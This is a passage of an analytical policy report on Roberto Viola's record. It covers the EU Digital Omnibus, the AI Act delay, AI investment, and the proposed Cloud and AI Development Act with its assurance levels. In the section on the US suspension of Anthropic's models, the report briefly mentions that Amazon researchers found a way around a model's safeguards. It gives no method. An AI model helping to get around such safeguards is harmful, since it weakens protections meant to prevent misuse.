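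The EU's data protection authorities disagreed. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports. The claim that the change merely follows the regulators' guidance and the courts is difficult to maintain when the regulators reject it. A court decides whether particular data are personal for a particular recipient, whereas a new definition would apply to every company in Europe, and many might decide for themselves that the GDPR no longer covered their data. Governments were persuaded and kept the existing definition, adding only clearer wording on coded data, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

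The rule on AI training has a better basis. The GDPR lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest", the use is necessary and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's. The data protection authorities had already accepted in 2024 that this could cover AI models, depending on the case. The Commission proposed to write that into the law and to give people an unconditional right to object.

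Industry's reaction suggests that the provision would do more than restate existing guidance. In June 2026 business groups feared that governments would drop it. Their letter, FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), said that without a workable legal basis European companies would have to train on smaller and less diverse datasets. They would have had less reason to worry if the existing guidance had been enough. Governments did include clarifications on AI training in their October position, which Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) summed up as more AI training and less data protection.

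The privacy campaign group noyb called the original package, before governments restored the definition, "the biggest attack on privacy rights in years" (quoted in Agence Europe's *‘omnibus’ simplification package marks start of long battle over EU’s digital framework*). EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* (2026) argues in more detail that the proposal goes well beyond a technical clean-up, because it changes the scope of the GDPR, the grounds for using data and the protection of sensitive information. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) cites a European Trade Union Institute study which found that the proposal would weaken employees' data protection, and notes that Uber drivers have used their right to see their data to defend their employment rights.

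### Start-ups or American technology companies?

Viola also told Euractiv that the package would benefit European start-ups, not US technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track corporate lobbying, argue instead that the Commission followed the wishes of large technology companies.

The European Commission document lists 45 organisations that met separately with officials preparing the omnibus. They include Google, IBM, Uber, Cloudflare, NetApp and two American business associations, as well as the European Startups Network and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models. Five are consumer or digital rights groups, including noyb, and none is a trade union. The list shows that business had much more access than its critics, but not whose arguments changed the text, and start-ups and American companies often wanted the same things.

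A better test is who can use the new rules. The most valuable of those reserved for smaller companies is a lighter regime for small cloud and data-processing providers, which officials expected to save them €588 million. Easier AI Act paperwork for small mid-caps would save only €2.5 million a year in total. Most of the other measures apply to companies of every size and nationality. A right to train AI on personal data is worth most to companies that already hold a lot of it, which in Europe are mainly American platforms. The Jacques Delors Centre therefore warns that looser rules could entrench foreign technology giants.

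Viola's best reply is that Google can cope with unclear rules and a start-up can't. A large company already has a legal department, so clearer rules may help a small competitor more, relative to its size. This argument is plausible for the AI omnibus, because the delay gives small firms time to wait for standards. It is less convincing for the data omnibus, because clearer rules don't give a start-up the data its competitors have. Even the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Digital Omnibus*, which describes the package as a step forward, also calls for public authorities to buy from European companies.

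Larger businesses have the opposite complaint. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE, in *Digital omnibus* (2026), welcomed the proposal but called it "still largely an administrative clean-up" that left the most important rules intact. By July, industry was complaining that the reform was too slow and digital rights groups that it went too far, according to *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026). Both criticisms can be partly right, because the AI omnibus mostly moves dates, whereas the data omnibus would change people's rights. *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a study for the European Parliament, likewise separates administrative simplification from more substantive changes. Viola describes both kinds of change as "simplification", which obscures the difference.

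### Enforcement first, then delay

In 2024 Viola said the priority was to enforce existing rules. The strongest argument that supporting a delay is consistent with this is that regulators can't enforce rules well when companies have no standards to follow and some countries have no authority to check that they comply. The Commission also did not delay its own power to enforce the duties for general-purpose AI models. It proposed that the AI Office also supervise AI systems built on general-purpose models and AI inside the largest online platforms, which officials estimated would require 50 more enforcement staff.

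The case against him is that the omnibus prevented any enforcement of the high-risk rules before December 2027. Those rules cover the biased loan and hiring decisions that he had cited since 2018 to explain why AI needs safeguards. He was also asking companies to trust a timetable that the Commission had just changed, less than a year before the main deadline. His two positions are consistent for general-purpose models, but for high-risk systems they are consistent only if the rules are delayed just once. The Commission's original plan handled this better than the final law because it tied the start of the rules to the arrival of the standards. With fixed dates, late standards would put companies in the same position in 2027 as in 2026, and Viola's argument would justify a second postponement as well as it did the first.

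## His views on digital sovereignty, investment and the United States

Viola's oldest argument about AI, which he made to Zicari in October 2018, is that Europe has world-class researchers, laboratories and start-ups but is behind North America and Asia in private investment. The Commission has since launched several investment plans based on the same view. In June 2026 it also proposed a law that would favour European suppliers in sensitive public contracts, and Viola went to Washington to argue that Europe could do this and stay close to the United States.

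### The 2018 targets

Viola told Zicari that the EU aimed to invest a total of €20 billion of public and private money in AI from 2018 to 2020, and then an average of €20 billion a year over the following decade. The Commission's own contribution to the first target was about €1.5 billion. The rest depended on national governments and companies, which Viola did not control.

The EU seems to have met the first target. The Commission's Joint Research Centre estimated AI investment at a minimum of €7.9 billion in 2019 and €12.7 billion in 2020, for a total of over €20 billion. These estimates are generous because they include related spending on skills, data and reorganisation. The second target runs to 2030, so it is too early to judge.

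Even so, the EU fell further behind the United States in AI investment. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, reported that the gap had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over €10 billion. It also criticised the Commission for leaving its targets unchanged since 2018. A fixed sum was a poor target because it took no account of what competitors were spending.

### AI factories and gigafactories

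Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and European start-ups often rent them from American cloud companies. In 2024 the EU changed the rules of its public supercomputing programme so that start-ups could train models on its machines, and that December it chose the first seven AI factories. Each combines a supercomputer with data and with staff who help companies use it.

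The gigafactories are a larger version of the same idea, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Von der Leyen announced them in February 2025 as part of InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion. Four gigafactories were planned, according to *Can EU’s €200B ‘InvestAI’ Initiative Close Europe’s AI Gap* in Communications of the ACM. As in 2018, most of the money was supposed to come from companies.

Viola told a media event at the European Parliament in October 2025 that "rules are not enough", according to Eunews. He said Europe had to "play the game and not just be the referee" by training its own algorithms and investing in gigafactories. He was talking about how professional journalism could survive AI, so the remark does not necessarily reflect his overall view of the AI Act.

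Public computing centres reduce how much money a start-up has to raise, but they don't create investors. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* starts its list of urgent measures with a unified European capital market, because European companies have trouble raising the sums that frontier AI requires. Finance ministers have argued about a unified market for a decade, and it lies outside the remit of Viola's department. Work within DG CONNECT's remit has also gone slowly. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* reports that the EU has scaled down its gigafactory plans. Smaller programmes are moving ahead, including €1 billion in funding calls to spread AI in industry and the public sector, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*.

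### Is the race only starting?

Viola told Puggioni in May 2026 that "the race for AI leadership is just starting" and that Europe had the people, the financial resources and the market size to be among the winners. The point about financial resources is compatible with his older complaint, because Europeans save a great deal but much of the money goes abroad. Enrico Letta's 2024 report on the single market, which Viola cited in the same interview as part of the EU's roadmap, estimated that about €300 billion of European savings leave each year, mainly for the United States.

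The figures on AI itself are less encouraging. Europe hosts only about 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Foundation models are the large models on which other AI products depend, and *AI power play* (Batista Cabanas and Heinz, 2026) attributes 40 of them to the United States, 15 to China and three to Europe. These numbers match Stanford University's count of notable models released in 2024, so they seem to cover only that year's output and to be out of date, but the gap is too large to be explained by timing.

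Viola's best defence is that Puggioni had already conceded the American and Chinese lead in general-purpose models and was asking him about AI for specific purposes. A company that makes AI for turbines or hospital scanners needs engineers and industrial data, which Europe has, and it can build on someone else's general model. Followers can also catch up. Even ICLE's *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall*, which criticises EU policy, notes that Chinese models have been narrowing the gap with the American frontier. Kaufmann (2026), in *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*, found many experts who thought European AI companies had a fighting chance if they established themselves quickly.

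But specialising leaves Europe dependent on the general models underneath. In July 2026, Viola's AI Office published the views of more than 100 experts, who expected frontier AI to drive one of the most consequential technology shifts in recent history (European Commission, *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness*, 2026). Viola had said in October 2025 that advantage in these technologies "is built over the years". If so, an early lead matters, and Europe can take little comfort from the race having only begun.

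Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's envoy for industrial AI, sees more urgency than Viola does. On 30 November 2026 he said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, and called for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Such a precise deadline is closer to a call for action than a forecast. Snabe also has an interest in these measures, since he chairs Siemens and was appointed weeks after the company had helped to roll back the AI Act, according to *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* (Stan, 2026). Still, he and Viola can both be right if the race is at an early stage and the leaders are pulling away fast. In that case the EU's timetable is a problem, because its main new law on cloud computing and AI is not due for adoption until late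 2027, around the end of Snabe's 12 months.

### The Tech Sovereignty Package

That law is part of the package that the Commission presented on 3 June 2026. The package also contains a second Chips Act, a strategy for open-source software and a plan for digital technology and AI in the energy sector, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026). The sums attached to it include an additional €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and €100 billion for cloud, AI and gigafactories. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) notes that these are mostly "mobilisation targets". The Commission hopes others will invest much of the money, as it also hoped in 2018.

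The European Commission's case for its proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) rests on market shares. According to the proposal, European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of the market. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, partly through special zones with faster permits. It would also give selected European frontier AI projects access to public computing power.

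The most disputed part concerns public contracts. The Act would sort cloud services into four "assurance levels" by how well they protect against foreign interference. The table combines the Commission's text with the summaries in Grosswald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* and Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*.

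| Level | Main conditions | Could an American-owned provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider established in the EU, customer data kept there | Yes, through a European subsidiary |
| 2 | Audited safeguards against foreign influence, open record of software suppliers | Possibly |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, conditions on staff such as citizenship | Only if the Commission recognises the United States |
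| 4 | No foreign control over the design or upkeep of the software | In effect, no |

Every public body would have to buy at least level 1. Governments would assess which of their activities matter for public order and assign those to a higher level. A town could probably keep its library catalogue with Amazon or Microsoft, while a defence ministry might have to use a European company for its planning systems. The Commission expects most public services not to need the highest levels. Private companies could still buy from anyone, although the Commission expects regulated industries to copy the public sector's choices over time.

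The United States would struggle to gain recognition at level 3. A country qualifies only if the EU has found its data protection adequate and its authorities cannot use their control of a provider to access data unlawfully or interrupt the service. The country must also let its providers offer cutting-edge technology and open its public cloud contracts to EU companies, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. American courts can order American companies to hand over data stored abroad, and better encryption or a data centre in Frankfurt doesn't change who owns the company. William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* therefore concludes that a provider's level would depend less on its engineering than on its corporate structure and home jurisdiction.

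### Three weeks without Anthropic's models

On 12 June, nine days after the Commission presented the package, the US government showed how such an interruption could happen. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The order applied even to foreign employees of American companies. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* reports that Amazon's chief executive had warned officials that his researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic responded to the order by shutting off both models for everyone.

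The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Mythos 5 returned that day for a limited group of approved organisations. Fable 5 returned to general use the next day, after Anthropic had strengthened its defences, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats the lifting of the order as one of several reversals in American policy.

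AI Frontiers judged at the time that Europe was not significantly worse off without Fable 5, but described cyber defence as the larger concern. The EU had obtained an earlier version of Mythos about two months after Anthropic began sharing it with American organisations so they could find weaknesses in their systems. A government that gets such a tool late has less time to repair its networks before attackers have something similar.

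### Viola in Washington

Viola spoke at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, on 24 June, while the order was still in force. The day before, the EU had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains and depend less on China. The Atlantic Council's announcement, *Roberto Viola on the EU’s tech sovereignty agenda and US-EU cooperation* (2026), listed the package and the proposed cloud law as topics of the conversation.

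Viola presented the EU's policy as a bid for trusted cooperation with the United States, according to *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break* (Dinzeo, 2026); "allied interdependence" is Dinzeo's phrase. Viola also warned that American limits on frontier models could make Europe more defensive by feeding fears that a critical technology could be, in his words, "switched on and off" by outsiders.

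Viola had expressed similar views before. In May he called the partnership with the United States "fundamental". In an earlier article on Africa, *Building Trust in the EU-Africa Digital Space*, he described a future in which "sovereignty, innovation, and trust go hand in hand". Fabrizia Benini, a head of unit in his department, also said in May that digital sovereignty should mean choice and control instead of isolation, according to Digital Watch's *EuroDIG 2026 debates Europe’s path towards digital sovereignty*.

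Other Europeans responded to the order more sharply. A Commission spokesperson said it underlined the need for technological sovereignty. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, wanted to reserve Europe's data and market primarily for European technology, according to CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor*. Salla's reaction supports Viola's prediction, since she was among the Parliament's most pro-technology members. The package came before the order, but the order could affect how strict Parliament and the Council make the final law.

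Interdependence describes the chip industry well. American chip designers depend on factories that use machines from the Dutch company ASML, so each side could hurt the other and has a reason not to. The German Marshall Fund's *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership* argues on similar grounds that splitting the two technology industries would be costly and self-defeating for both. With frontier models, however, the dependence runs almost entirely one way. Washington cut off access within a day, and Europe had no comparable model to withhold. Viola's position therefore relies on American goodwill in the area where he was warning it might fail. The Atlantic Council itself thinks the United States may one day keep the full versions of its models at home and let foreigners have weaker ones.

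The proposed law would do little about this danger. It treats the delivery of an AI system over the internet as a cloud service, but excludes the system itself and the underlying model. A hospital could run an American model on an entirely European cloud, meet its assurance level and still lose the model if the US government ordered the developer to withdraw it. Only the support for European frontier projects addresses that risk, and it would take years to produce a replacement.

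### Too closed, or not closed enough?

ICLE, an American think tank that is often critical of technology regulation, argues that the law could cut Europe off from the best American AI in cybersecurity, intelligence and defence, where quality matters most. This objection is weaker because the law's definition of cloud excludes models, so a European provider could still host an American model if the developer agreed. But some developers may offer their strongest models only through their own servers or American clouds, which would rule those models out at level 4. ICLE is therefore right about the most sensitive uses, though its argument has little bearing on ordinary public services.

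Cloud providers will not know which level they need until governments finish their risk assessments, and public bodies may put off moving to the cloud in the meantime, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). Such delays would be awkward for Viola, who has wanted faster adoption of AI since 2018.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, wants Europe to go further. In November 2025 it said that Europe imported more than 80% of its digital services and that simpler rules, such as those in the Digital Omnibus, would not change this. It proposes a preference for European suppliers, which would make the state an "anchor customer" whose orders give a young company income and credibility. The proposal is a serious answer to Viola's investment problem, because investors are more willing to fund a company that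 has a large contract. The alliance's members would also profit from it, and taxpayers might pay more for weaker products.

The proposal would require public buyers to give credit for "European added value" when they compare bids for cloud services and AI systems, but a foreign company could still win outside the higher assurance levels. The weight given to that credit will matter a great deal to European suppliers, and Parliament and the Council can change it. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) expects the core of the framework to survive their negotiations. RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* accepts that dependence on foreign technology is a strategic liability but asks whether the Commission will keep its resolve. Many of the provisions are due to take effect after Donald Trump, whose government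 alarmed Europe in June 2026, has left office.
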